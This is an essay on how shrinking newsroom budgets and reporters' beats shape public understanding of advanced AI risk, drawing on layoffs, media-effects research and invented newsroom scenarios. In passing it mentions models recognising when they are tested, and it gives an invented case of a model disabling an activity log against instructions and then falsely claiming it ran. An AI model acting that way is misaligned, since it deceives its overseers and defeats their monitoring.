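# How newsroom economics shapes public understanding of advanced AI risk

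## The question, and how a news story about AI is made

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them. Advanced AI risk is the chance that highly capable systems cause large-scale harm. It comes in three kinds. People may misuse a system, for instance to attack computer networks or to get help with a biological weapon. A system may fail by accident, producing faulty code or false information where lives or infrastructure depend on it. Or people may lose control of a system, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) classifies the risks slightly differently, treating loss of control as a type of malfunction and adding "systemic" risks such as damage to the labour market.

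Few people outside AI companies can examine advanced AI systems closely, so most of the public depends on other people's accounts, often a reporter's. Bengio's team find solid evidence for some harms, such as AI-generated fraud and cyberattacks, while the case for others rests on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. They add that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Good evidence is therefore hard to get, and the companies that hold most of it have products to sell. News organisations, meanwhile, have less money and fewer reporters than they used to. Does that shortage change what the public understands about the risks?

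If it does, the effect has to pass through several steps. Money determines how much time a reporter has. Time affects which sources the reporter can find and check. Sources affect what goes into the article, and the article may then affect what readers and officials think or do. Any of these steps can fail. A rich newspaper may assign nobody to AI, a hurried reporter may already know the right expert, and a bad article may go unread. *Analyzing Media Messages* (Riffe, Lacy and Fico, 2005), a textbook on studying news content, places the article in the middle of a similar sequence. It treats the article as a result of the outlet's market, its staffing and its reporters' dealings with sources, and as a possible cause of what audiences later believe.

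### One model release, from briefing to headline

In this fictional example, a company plans to release a new model on Thursday. On Monday, its press officer emails a reporter at a mid-sized newspaper and offers a briefing under embargo, meaning that she gets the information early but agrees not to publish it before a set time, here ten o'clock on Thursday morning. Her beat, or regular assignment, is the technology business, which includes phones, social media and chip companies' earnings. The paper once had a science correspondent but did not replace him when he left. The paper's finances have therefore already affected the story by influencing who will write it.

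On Tuesday the reporter gets a forty-minute video call with the head of research and a package of material: a press release, charts of test scores, quotations ready to paste and a 150-page safety document. Scholars call such material an information subsidy because an interested party supplies it, which lowers the newsroom's cost of producing a story. Suppose everything in it is true. On page 94 the company's testers admit that the model sometimes recognised when it was being tested, which makes their reassuring results harder to trust. (This also happens outside the example. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection.) Reading the whole document would take a day, and the reporter has two other stories due, so she reads only the six-page summary.

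On Wednesday she seeks outside comment. This embargo bars her from showing the document to anyone, and the independent testers have signed confidentiality agreements with the company. She phones a professor who has not seen the model and gets a sensible, general remark about caution. With two more weeks she might have found a former employee, or persuaded a laboratory to try the model. She also drafts a sharp paragraph about promises the company has broken, then softens it because the company invites twenty reporters to these briefings and could easily drop her. Access journalism carries this danger because it depends on the continued cooperation of the people it covers.

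Every outlet with the briefing publishes at ten on Thursday, and one that publishes at noon will have lost its readers to the others. The editor can choose a headline about a model that beats doctors at diagnosis or one about the company's warning that its model could help someone build a bioweapon. Both are accurate and come from the company's package. The editor picks the one more likely to draw clicks, because clicks bring in advertising money. By Friday the reporter is covering chip earnings and still hasn't read page 94.

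Shortage of time explains why the story leans on the company's material, but a newsroom under the same pressure could produce either the cheerful headline or the frightening one. Outside funding can also affect coverage. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters inside news organisations, had paid the reporter who wrote an NBC News story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofit critics. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the funding. Such a grant could have paid for the invented reporter's two weeks, but it would also have given the company a reason to question her motives.

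### Four things called public understanding

"Public understanding" can refer to at least four things: attention (whether people think about the subject at all), concern (how much it worries them), factual knowledge, and a sense of how likely the risks are that matches the evidence. One can change without the others. After a week of headlines about extinction, a reader may be attentive and frightened but still unable to name one thing a current model can do.

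Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which subjects people and officials think important, and research on it is mostly about attention. In the founding study, which Riffe and colleagues describe, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked undecided voters which issues mattered most in an election campaign and coded the campaign coverage of nine news outlets. The voters' ranking closely matched the media's, but this correlation alone doesn't show whether editors were leading voters or following them.

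To frame a subject is to select and stress some aspects of it to promote a particular reading. De Vreese and Lecheler warn in *Framing Theory* that scholars share no single definition of framing. They borrow theirs from earlier work, which defines a frame as a central idea or story line that gives meaning to events. In the invented newsroom, choosing between the doctors and the bioweapon is a choice of frame. Deciding to keep AI on the front page for a month would be agenda-setting, whichever frame the editor preferred.

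Public concern about AI may also have causes that owe little to recent coverage. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reposted in August, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that the public has a negative view of AI but blames a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. Amodei is not neutral, since he is rejecting the alternative explanation that warnings from AI leaders like himself are to blame. Still, anyone who credits or blames the press for public worry has to address his explanation.

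The sense of probability is the hardest of the four to measure, because there is no settled figure to compare it with. Researchers can compare the public's estimates with those of experts, but the experts may be wrong too. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within about ten years at 10%. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that journalists repeat such round numbers and seldom ask what supports them. A reader who remembers the 10% knows Hubinger's opinion, but she can't tell whether to share it if the article leaves out his reasons.

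### Four complaints about the press

In September 2026, the dispute over AI coverage became unusually intense. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had quit Anthropic, saying that AI might wipe out humanity, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Critics agree that the coverage is flawed but disagree about what is wrong with it.

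One complaint is that the press repeats company hype. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, argues in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that reporting tends to follow industry sources and take their claims at face value. Nielsen has the best evidence of any of the critics here, including British and Canadian studies and a review of 30 published papers. But most of it predates the boom in coverage of generative AI, so we can't infer much from it about the autumn of 2026.

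Another complaint is that the press exaggerates catastrophe. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the technology industry of talking reporters into doomsday stories for which Coxon and others had offered no evidence. His partly economic explanation is that such stories let outlets chase clicks without challenging wealth and power. He offers no measurements, but the claim about clicks can be tested. The same complaint comes from the political right. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) accuses the American broadcast networks of embracing an AI panic, at a time when President Trump was calling the extinction fears a "hoax".

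The opposite complaint is that the press neglects catastrophic risk. The simplest version would be that it publishes too few articles or does too little digging of the page-94 sort. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) makes a narrower complaint. Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in futurist movements and now criticises them, thinks the situation is urgent and says many journalists know little about the ideology that helped launch the race to build superintelligence. On this view, reporters give plenty of space to people who talk about extinction but miss where the danger comes from.

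Finally, critics say that the press neglects present harms. Jones, writing for the British campaign Pull the Plug, worries that inflated warnings hide everyday damage such as copyright theft. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a similar argument about data centres and military AI, though she criticises executives more than reporters. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, suggest an economic reason. They interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 and concluded that stories about AI in everyday life get less coverage because they are less sensational and so bring in less attention and advertising revenue. They acknowledge that they studied the scholars' beliefs about AI stories and did not examine the stories themselves.

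These complaints overlap more than they seem to. Bode and Jones see alarm as a form of hype, because a product that could end the world sounds like a powerful product. Jones calls this "criti-hype". A researcher who sorted articles into positive and negative would therefore miss their point. Both charges of neglect need a standard for how much coverage a risk deserves, and counting articles doesn't provide one. Both charges can also be true, because a reporter who has no time for page 94 probably has no time to investigate a data centre's water supply either.

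### What each kind of study can establish

Content analysis is the systematic coding of a sample of articles for features such as sources, tone and topics. It is the right tool for finding out what the press published. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), for example, used articles from several countries to calculate what share of each country's coverage dealt with each category of AI risk. The shares differed between countries for every category except privacy and security. The counts do not explain these differences, which might be due to law, local events, politics or money.

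A survey experiment tests how a text affects its readers. Researchers show a passage to a randomly chosen group of respondents, then question everyone. Because chance alone decided who read the passage, any difference in the answers beyond sampling noise must come from reading it. The weakness is that newspaper readers can skip a passage that researchers put in front of respondents.

Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared the effects of survey texts with those of real announcements. In March 2007 they gave 346 Americans a short text saying that the trust fund of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, would run dry in 2018. Another 163 people saw nothing. After the government made a similar announcement in April, the researchers questioned the untreated group again. They also compared the change among people likely to have seen the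 news with the change among people unlikely to have seen it. They ran a second survey on Medicare with another polling firm, and a further study on a new citizenship test. The survey texts raised knowledge and shifted attitudes, but the real announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. Among people who had seen the facts in the media, the effects were smaller than in the survey experiments, and some ran in the opposite direction. Many people could recall the facts but had not changed their opinions, which is good evidence that knowledge and concern change separately. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, similarly found that newspapers had larger effects in the laboratory than in the field. A large effect in a survey experiment on AI news is therefore best read as what coverage could do to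 someone who paid attention to it.

Barabas and Jerit used the Medicare announcement as a natural experiment, in which events outside the researcher's control expose some people or places to a cause and not others. This is the design to look for in studies of newsroom finances, because researchers can't choose at random which newspapers go bankrupt.

Content analysis alone cannot show causation. To show that one thing causes another, Riffe and colleagues write, a researcher must establish that the cause comes first and that the two vary together, and must rule out rival explanations. Their example involves newsroom economics. Saturday newspapers carry less news about local government because advertisers buy less space in that edition, which leaves less room for news of any kind. Someone who had only the articles would see the pattern but could easily get the cause wrong, for example by supposing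 that officials do less work on Fridays.

Suppose a researcher codes a thousand articles about AI and finds that newspapers with small staffs quote companies more often. A lack of money may be the cause, but those papers may have quoted companies just as often before they shrank, or they may serve towns with no AI researchers to interview. And since the companies keep so much information to themselves, a well-funded newsroom might have to quote them nearly as much. The researcher can't tell which explanation is right from the articles alone, because they don't show how much time each reporter had.

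*The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025) examines the spread of Craigslist, a classified-advertising website, across American counties in stages between 1995 and 2009. The staggered timing allowed a comparison between newspapers that had just lost advertising and newspapers that had not lost it yet. Butts (2025) summarises the results in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*. Classified advertisements had brought in about 30% of newspaper revenue on average. When newspapers lost that revenue, publishers cut the local politics desk first and largely spared sports and entertainment. Mentions of candidates in local congressional races fell by an average of 12%, and more extreme candidates did better at the polls. The study traces nearly every step from lost revenue to changed votes, but it covers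 local politics, where reporters can attend council meetings. Applying the result to AI, where the companies control most of the information, is an inference.

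## Shrinking newsroom budgets

### Who pays for news

A newspaper sells articles to readers and sells the readers' attention to advertisers. In the United States, advertisers used to provide most of the money. Someone who bought the paper for the used-car listings or the football scores also helped pay for a reporter to cover planning meetings, even if he never read her articles. Economists call this a cross-subsidy. The internet dismantled it, as Craigslist took much of the classified advertising and readers could get the scores elsewhere for free. The Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025), a Columbia University study of publishers' dealings with technology companies, describes Google's owner, Alphabet, and Facebook's owner, Meta, as an advertising duopoly.

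Publishers turned to subscriptions and to visitors from search engines. A reader who clicks on a newspaper's link in Google sees advertisements and may buy a subscription. If an AI-written answer above the links tells her enough, she doesn't click, and the newspaper loses the advertising views and the possible subscription, even though its reporter may have supplied the facts. The Tow Center cites a February 2025 estimate that AI search tools send 95.7% less click-through traffic than ordinary Google search. The estimate comes from TollBit, which runs a marketplace for publishers and AI firms and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

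In February 2026 Matt Murray, executive editor of the Washington Post, told staff in a memo that the paper's traffic from unpaid search results had fallen by nearly half in three years (Tobitt, *Washington Post to cut one-third of all staff*, 2026). Northwestern University's Medill journalism school found that total web traffic to 100 of the largest newspapers had dropped by more than 45% in four years (What Works, *Digital startups are a bright spot*, 2025). In October 2026 Medill reported that the digital audience was still shrinking (Editor and Publisher, *Local news losses accelerate as digital traffic plunges, Medill warns*, 2026).

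AI answers probably don't explain all of this. Google didn't make them generally available to American searchers until May 2024, more than a year into the period Murray described. Facebook had begun to withdraw from news in 2022.

Newspaper jobs have fallen along with revenue. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* reports Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showing that jobs in the American newspaper industry fell 8%, from 85,700 in December 2024 to a preliminary 78,800 a year later. These figures include jobs outside the newsroom. Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) gives a national average of 7.8 local journalists per 100,000 people, down from about 40 in 2002. Nearly three newspapers closed each week over the past year, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), and 238 American counties now have no locally based source of news.

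The New York Times is the main exception. It has doubled its staff over the past decade, as Bauder (2026) notes in *Jeff Bezos’ mass layoffs at the Washington Post*, and owes much of its success to games and product recommendations. They in effect subsidize its journalism, as classified ads once did.

### Why investigations lose money even in good times

Accountability reporting checks whether powerful people and institutions do what they claim to do. The economist James Hamilton has spent much of his career explaining why the market supplies too little of it. In *All the News That's Fit to Sell* (2004), he borrows the political economist Anthony Downs's distinction between the information people want for their jobs, for buying things, for entertainment and for voting. People who lack information of the first three kinds bear the loss themselves, so they will spend money or attention to get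 it. But one vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen gains very little by studying the candidates, even though everyone gains if many citizens do.

In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), Hamilton examined a Raleigh News & Observer investigation of North Carolina's probation system that led the state to reform it. He estimated that every dollar the paper spent on the investigation brought about $287 in benefits during the first year of the reforms, mostly because people on probation committed fewer murders. Hamilton studied successful investigations, so the average return must be lower. But the newspaper couldn't have collected even a small part of that benefit, because the people whose lives the investigation saved don't know who they are, and many of them probably never bought the paper.

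Suppose a reporter costs her newspaper $50 an hour, and advertising earns the paper $10 for every thousand views. She can rewrite an AI company's press release in two hours, for $100. Or she can spend 500 hours finding out whether the company kept its safety promises, which costs $25,000 in wages and another $10,000 for lawyers to review the article.

| | Press release rewrite | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
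| Reporter's time | 2 hours, $100 | 500 hours, $25,000 |
| Legal review | none | $10,000 |
| Total cost | $100 | $35,000 |
| Views needed to break even | 10,000 | 3.5 million |
| Result at 50,000 views | $400 profit | $34,500 loss |

The investigation needs 350 times as many readers, and even this figure understates the gap because some investigations find nothing. If half of them fail before reaching the lawyers, each successful one has to cover $60,000 in costs and needs six million views.

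Falling traffic makes investigations even harder to justify financially. If every article loses 45% of its views, a rewrite that used to draw 20,000 views draws 11,000 and still makes $10, while an investigation that used to break even loses $15,750. An editor who decides based on profit will keep the rewrites and drop the investigation, even without any wish to please the AI company.

Subscriptions make it easier to recover the cost of an investigation. If each subscriber pays $100 a year, only 350 new subscribers would cover the cost of this one in the first year, which is one reason newspapers that rely on subscriptions still investigate. But readers have to subscribe because of that article, and a competitor can summarise its findings the same afternoon for $100, because copyright protects an article's wording but not the facts in it.

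Something like this happened in Idaho. The Idaho Statesman, Boise's daily paper, reported that when Meta bought land for a data centre in nearby Kuna, it also acquired seven water rights, totalling around three million gallons a day. In March 2026 the Utah-based Deseret News (2026) reported the finding and credited the Statesman. This was proper journalistic practice and spread useful information, but Deseret News readers didn't need to pay the Statesman to learn it.

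### The Washington Post, February 2026

On 4 February 2026 the Washington Post announced it was cutting one-third of its staff. Within two weeks, trade reporters wrote that it had cut nearly half its newsroom. Both figures can be right, because the staff includes employees who aren't journalists.

Early reports blurred the difference. Washingtonian, for instance, paired the one-third figure with a total of about 300 jobs, but 300 was roughly the number of union members who had lost their jobs. Farhi obtained a fuller tally from the Post journalists' union for *Actually, the Washington Post Layoffs Were a Bigger Bloodbath Than You Thought*. The tally also included people outside the union contract, including staff in foreign bureaus and editors and managers in Washington. By that count, the paper was cutting 350 to 375 of its 790 journalists, or 44% to 47.5%.

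Murray later told staff that about 400 journalists remained in a company of 1,300, according to Highbrow Magazine's *Data Shows ‘Washington Post’ Layoffs Disproportionately Affected Union Members of Color*. His numbers fit the union's tally. If those 1,300 people were the two-thirds who stayed, the company had started with about 1,950 and lost about 650. Journalists would then have made up about 40% of the original staff but more than half of the losses.

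The Post closed its sports and books sections and laid off all its Middle East correspondents. The desk covering the Washington area shrank from more than 40 people to about a dozen, according to a staff member cited in *Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce* (Folkenflik, 2026). Murray's memo listed technology among the subjects on which the paper would now concentrate, but about three-quarters of the 20-person technology team lost their jobs, according to a report by the media newsletter Status that Tobitt cites. They included Caroline O'Donovan, who covered Amazon, the company founded by the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos.

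Market pressure only partly explains these cuts, because a newsroom's budget also depends on how much its owner is willing to lose. The Post lost an estimated $100 million in 2024, and its search traffic had collapsed. But about 250,000 readers cancelled their subscriptions after Bezos blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris shortly before that year's presidential election. Martin Baron, the paper's former editor, accepts that the business problems were acute but says that decisions from the top made them "infinitely worse". Bezos, whose fortune Bloomberg put at $261 billion, could also have kept covering the losses.

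### McClatchy, September 2026

McClatchy owns 30 American newspapers, including the Idaho Statesman and the Raleigh paper that Hamilton studied. On 10 September 2026 it laid off more than 90 unionised journalists and media workers at 17 publications. The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026) puts this at about 40% of the union's McClatchy members. An Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (2026), attributes a figure of about 30% to the union. Neither figure includes editors outside the union or any cuts at McClatchy's 13 non-unionised papers.

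The Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving a staff of nine, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*. McClatchy also laid off the Charlotte Observer's only two investigative reporters, the Miami Herald's city hall reporter and the last reporter assigned to local government and schools in Tacoma. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram lost a suburban reporter who had covered data centre developments.

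McClatchy's explanation could be an example in Hamilton's book. Greg Farmer, the executive in charge of local news, wrote that the company had deliberately kept up its spending on local reporters for five years and measured the results. "We cannot continue investing where subscriber interest does not support the investment," he told staff. According to the union, an award-winning investigative reporter in Washington state was told that readers didn't care. Readers may well not have cared enough to pay, but that is weak evidence of what the reporting was worth to the people who lived there.

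The company also told the Idaho union that the layoffs were not due to an inability to pay wages. Mills Rodrigo treats this as a sign that McClatchy had a choice. But under American labour law, an employer that says in bargaining that it can't pay may have to show the union its accounts, so McClatchy may have had a reason to say this even if money was short. Still, the company has found money for AI. Its "content scaling agent" turns staff articles into summaries and new versions, and one technical analysis found that AI-generated material made up as much as 20% of the articles at two of its papers. In the invented example, such a tool would cut the cost of a rewrite from $100 towards zero.

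AI could also make investigations cheaper. A model can read a 150-page safety document in minutes, and the Tow Center lists analyzing large datasets among the uses newsrooms are exploring. But reporters still have to persuade frightened employees to talk, and newsrooms still have to pay lawyers.

### What the cuts mean for data centre stories

A week before the layoffs, the Idaho Statesman's *Meta turns on its $1.2B Idaho data center* (2026) covered the opening of Meta's data centre in Kuna, relying mostly on two Meta managers and a delighted mayor. The article also cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre in their area, and it explains why readers can't directly compare the capacity of Meta's solar farms with the electricity the site uses. But the reporter couldn't get several basic facts. Meta wouldn't disclose how many servers it had installed, its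 spokesman didn't know how much water the site would need when its sealed cooling system wasn't enough on its own, and the power company doesn't reveal how much electricity individual customers use.

Some of this information was available elsewhere. In June, the research group Epoch AI had published *Meta Kuna* (2026), an estimate based partly on satellite images and visible cooling equipment. It puts the site's computing power at the equivalent of 173,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and the power supply for its computers at 152 megawatts. A full-time AI reporter would have been more likely to know of the estimate, but a Boise paper with nine people left is very unlikely to have one.

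Data centre stories can also be slow to report. Nondisclosure agreements hid negotiations over a Louisiana project from local residents, and Hawkins (2026), in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, found developers using the same tactic around the country. Each agreement adds hours of public records requests and phone calls, which moves the story from the table's cheap column towards its expensive one.

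Baker (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Where Local Journalists Aren't*, matched a database of American data centres against the *Local Journalist Index* and found that half of the projects were in communities with too few reporters to scrutinise them. Baker works for Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for public support for local journalism. The result may be less striking than Baker suggests, because the group's own index places about 70% of counties below the national average for local journalists. By the index's count, more than 209 million people, about three in five Americans, live where essential local reporting has all but disappeared. If Baker's threshold for "too few" is similar, data centres are no more likely than the average American to be in a badly covered place. The finding shows that many projects get little scrutiny, but not that the industry is seeking out towns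 without reporters.

### More AI stories from fewer reporters

Shrinking newsroom budgets do not seem to have reduced coverage of AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined popular English-language news sites and found that attention to AI, already high, rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. American newspapers were cutting jobs throughout that period. Coverage might have grown even more if newsrooms had kept their staff.

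Costs may explain this. The newspapers in the Craigslist study protected sports coverage ahead of politics, and a model release is more like a football match than a planning meeting, because it happens at a known time, many people want to read about it, and somebody else supplies most of the material. A shrinking newsroom can therefore publish more AI stories than before while doing less to check them. The Post kept technology as a priority with far fewer technology reporters, which fits this pattern, though one newspaper isn't enough to establish it.

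The McClatchy cuts offer a way to test the idea, because they hit some newsrooms much harder than others. *McClatchy's post-layoff future* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that some lost three unionised reporters while others lost eight or twelve. A researcher could compare the AI stories in these papers before and after September 2026 and count how many contained facts the reporter had found independently. The comparison would be imperfect because McClatchy says it cut where subscribers showed little interest, so the papers that lost the most reporters may already have differed from the others.

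There is also some evidence that expensive reporting can survive budget cuts. In *Public demand for data-center answers creates an opportunity for local news*, Lau (2026) describes how local reporters around the country have turned data centres into a beat. Hamilton's categories help to explain why this costly subject might survive. A resident who fears for her water supply or electricity bill wants information for her own use, and she may pay for it. Stories about human extinction can attract readers as entertainment. Reporting on whether a company's safety tests are any good mainly informs voters. It may take 500 hours, and no single reader can do much with the answer, so it is the part of AI coverage that newsroom cuts are most likely to have reduced, if they have reduced any.

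## Beats: which desk covers AI

Whether a newspaper has someone whose job is to check an AI company's safety tests depends on its beats, the subjects and institutions it assigns reporters to cover continuously. Williams and Clifford (2009) explain in *Mapping the Field*, a Cardiff University report on British science journalists, that beat reporters build up expertise and good working relations with sources. General reporters, by contrast, cover whatever comes up.

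Even before a reporter starts writing, her beat affects which events she sees, whom she phones and what counts as news. Science reporters follow conferences, press briefings and journal publication dates, while business reporters follow earnings calls. Late in the afternoon, a reporter phones the contacts she already has from her beat. A business editor wants something that could move a share price, while a science editor wants a finding. Only 23% of the 42 specialists who answered the Cardiff survey said that most of their stories began with their own investigation, so the routine supply of events and contacts matters a great deal.

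### One safety report, five desks

Suppose an AI company publishes a report on its new model. Testers asked the model to speed up a database and told it not to switch off the activity log. It switched the log off in 14 of 200 runs and, when asked about it, answered that the log had been running throughout. This example is invented, and the reactions below are guesses based on what each desk usually covers.

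| Desk | Phones first | Likely opening |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Investors and large customers | The finding could delay a launch that the company's revenue depends on |
| Consumer technology | The company's press office | Whether people who use the chatbot at home should worry |
| Science | Researchers who design such tests | What the testers asked for, and how often the model gave a false answer |
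| National security | Defence officials | Whether the armed forces use the same model |
| Politics | Legislators and lobbyists | Who wants new rules and who is blocking them |

All five stories could be accurate, but the science reporter is the most likely to ask what 14 out of 200 means. If the testers had told the model to finish the job at any cost, the result is weaker evidence about ordinary use than if nothing in the instructions encouraged false answers. At the same 7% rate, a model that handled a million such jobs a day would give 70,000 false answers. But the science reporter may never ask whether a hospital has bought the model, and may not know that legislators are about to vote on a bill about safety reports.

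Stories can also change desks as they grow. *Covering Controversial Science* (Russell, 2006) describes Chris Mooney and Matthew Nisbet's review of 17 months of American reporting on the teaching of evolution. As the dispute moved into politics and the courts, political and general reporters took over. They gave little scientific background and lent undue credibility to "intelligent design", the religious alternative. In Britain, however, Williams and Clifford found almost no evidence that editors in 2009 were still taking big stories away from science specialists.

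For a while, coverage of AI catastrophe stayed on the features pages. In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview recorded shortly before the 2024 American election, the host remarks that magazines ran sympathetic profiles of people who feared AI. But he was willing to bet that the New York Times hadn't run a big column in the past month on whether Harris or Trump would handle the danger better. (Such a column appeared a few days later.) Hashim, a journalist who also works for the Tarbell Center, replied that most reporters treated these fears as a curious belief that some people hold. Reporters who see the fears that way can write a good profile of the people who hold them, but they have no reason to ask a candidate about them.

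### The decline of the science section

In 1989, 95 American newspapers ran a weekly science section. Only 44 did by 1992, according to Russell, who found at least 34 in 2005. *The further decline of science sections* (2013), from the National Association of Science Writers, cites a count of 19. The counts come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough.

Two-thirds of the science sections that disappeared did so between 1989 and 1992, when newspapers were still making good money and Craigslist didn't exist, so the internet can't explain most of the decline. Russell links the sections' popularity in the 1980s partly to computer advertisements, and says they never kept a strong advertising base.

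Many of the surviving sections turned to health. More than two-thirds of the 34 had titles mainly about health, up from about half in 1992. The share titled simply "Science" fell from 30% to 12%, or about four newspapers nationwide. The Portland Oregonian's "Science" became "Accent on Health & Fitness". This fits Hamilton's categories from the previous section well, since a reader can use advice about her own heart but can't do much with a report on gene-editing policy. A health reporter who can read a clinical trial is well trained to read a safety test, but a fitness page has no room to report the result.

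A science section also kept people on staff who could cover unexpected events. The Nation's *Unpopular Science* (2009) describes a San Francisco Chronicle medical writer specializing in infectious diseases who took a buyout in March 2009, just as news of swine flu was emerging from Mexico. That same month the Boston Globe closed its health and science section, moving health to the lifestyle pages and science to the Monday business section, where a story about a new technology appears among stories about companies.

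In Britain, by contrast, the number of science, health and environment journalists in the national media grew. Williams and Clifford counted 43 in 1989 and 82.5 in 2005. The BBC, which is publicly funded, went from two to 30, about 70% of the increase. Reporters were still short of time, and 22% of those surveyed said they could no longer check their facts sufficiently.

### Science and climate desks since 2025

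Climate desks are probably the closest precedent for an AI desk, because newsrooms built them quickly to cover a technical subject with large political stakes. The New York Times set up an independent climate team in 2017, and the Washington Post expanded its own to more than 30 journalists in 2022, according to reportearth's *The Washington Post and the tragic decline of newspapers*.

Climate desks have proved easy to dismantle. Nieman Reports' *What Is Happening to Climate Journalism?* (2026) reports that the Washington Post laid off 14 climate journalists in February 2026, or 74% of the desk. That implies the desk had about 19 people before the layoffs, already down more than a third from its peak, and about five after. CBS News gutted its climate team in late 2025 and laid off its one remaining climate reporter in April 2026.

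NPR, the American public radio network, reorganised its newsroom as it made cuts to fill an $8 million gap in a $300 million budget. Managers planned to put science and climate on a single desk but moved the climate staff to the National desk instead, Folkenflik (2026) reported in *NPR trims jobs in newsroom overhaul*. NPR cut 28 positions from a newsroom of 425 employees (about 7%), including two of the ten on the climate team (20%). Legal Planet's *NPR Cut Its Climate Desk* (2026) adds that, by its author's own count, the science desk shrank by half. NPR answered that it had not cut climate coverage disproportionately and that the merger would include climate in more of its reporting. Chance could explain the loss of two climate positions, but it is a less likely explanation for the loss of half the science desk.

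These cuts also affect AI coverage directly, because climate and energy reporters cover data centres. Evan Halper, another specialist the Post has lost, covered the energy business there and wrote about Virginians breathing exhaust from data centres' diesel generators and about technology firms courting utility regulators. The New York Times, again the exception, hired him for its climate desk in October 2026, according to Talking Biz News' *NY Times hires Washington Post biz energy reporter Halper* (2026).

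### Where AI reporters work now

Most AI reporting comes from technology publications, such as The Verge and Ars Technica, and from the technology sections of large newspapers. Hashim told Filan that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal all had people dedicated to AI. He thought technology had become so important that general newspapers had taken on the work that trade papers do for smaller industries. Farmers, for example, read farming newsletters because no newspaper needs several full-time farming reporters.

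Some reporters have now spent years on the AI beat. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Drew (2026) and Jared Perlo of NBC News discuss covering frontier AI. Drew works for The Information, a technology trade publication whose readers already know what a frontier model is, while Perlo has to explain it to a television network's audience.

In October 2026, five months after the cuts to its science staff, NPR announced *Machine Gods*, a weekly podcast with Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who used to host a technology podcast at the New York Times. They promise to examine what AI companies do as well as what they say, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They call their approach "AI realism", which means taking the technology seriously without assuming that everyone is doomed. The hosts are experienced and may do this well, but a weekly show does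 a different job from a science desk, whose reporters can tell colleagues elsewhere in the newsroom that a claim looks wrong.

The Post's choices are harder to interpret. Legal Planet's *A Lot Fewer Climate Reporters at the Washington Post* (2026) points out that the paper called technology a priority while laying off staff including Nitasha Tiku, whose story about Elon Musk cutting safeguards at his AI company, xAI, was on that day's front page. Politics and government remain the largest part of the paper's news operation, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. If most of the remaining reporters cover politics, more AI stories will probably look like the last row of the table.

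The AI reporters who spoke to Hashim said their main difficulty is that too much happens for the number of people covering it. He mainly blames the finances of journalism, but he also thinks that building an AI desk takes time and that the subject changes faster than newsrooms can hire. Checking a technical claim often depends on knowing whom to ask, which also takes time to learn. One reporter who was moving from cryptocurrency to AI needed a Tarbell residency to learn the subject and build sources.

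Adding reporters doesn't necessarily add different stories. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic describes a "swarming effect", in which journalists conclude that the whole world is discussing something because everyone on their social media feeds is. British science reporters similarly complained in 2009 that their news desks wanted stories mainly because competitors might run them. Ten AI reporters could therefore all cover the same model release without any of them reading its safety report.

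### Do specialists write better stories?

The best measurement comes from medicine. *Does It Matter Who Writes Medical News Stories?* (Wilson, Robertson and colleagues, 2010) used 1,337 stories about treatments and tests that Australian outlets had published since 2004. Two reviewers had marked each story against ten criteria, including whether it described harms, quantified benefits, consulted independent experts and avoided relying heavily on a press release. Each story's score was the percentage of applicable criteria it met. Stories by specialist health journalists averaged 59.6%, and those by general reporters averaged 44.8%.

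Some of that gap exists because specialists tend to work for better newspapers, but about 12 points remained after adjusting for the outlet, or a little more than one extra criterion out of ten. Stories from news agencies such as Reuters also scored about seven points higher than those by general reporters. A newspaper that can't afford a specialist might therefore serve its readers better by buying agency copy than by assigning whichever reporter is free.

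Eight people wrote all 228 of the specialists' stories, and the analysis adjusted for the outlet but not for the individual writer. Two or three unusually good journalists could therefore account for much of the specialists' advantage, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published margins. The outlet also mattered more than the type of author. The best and worst outlets were 26 points apart, and the two worst were both television current affairs programmes.

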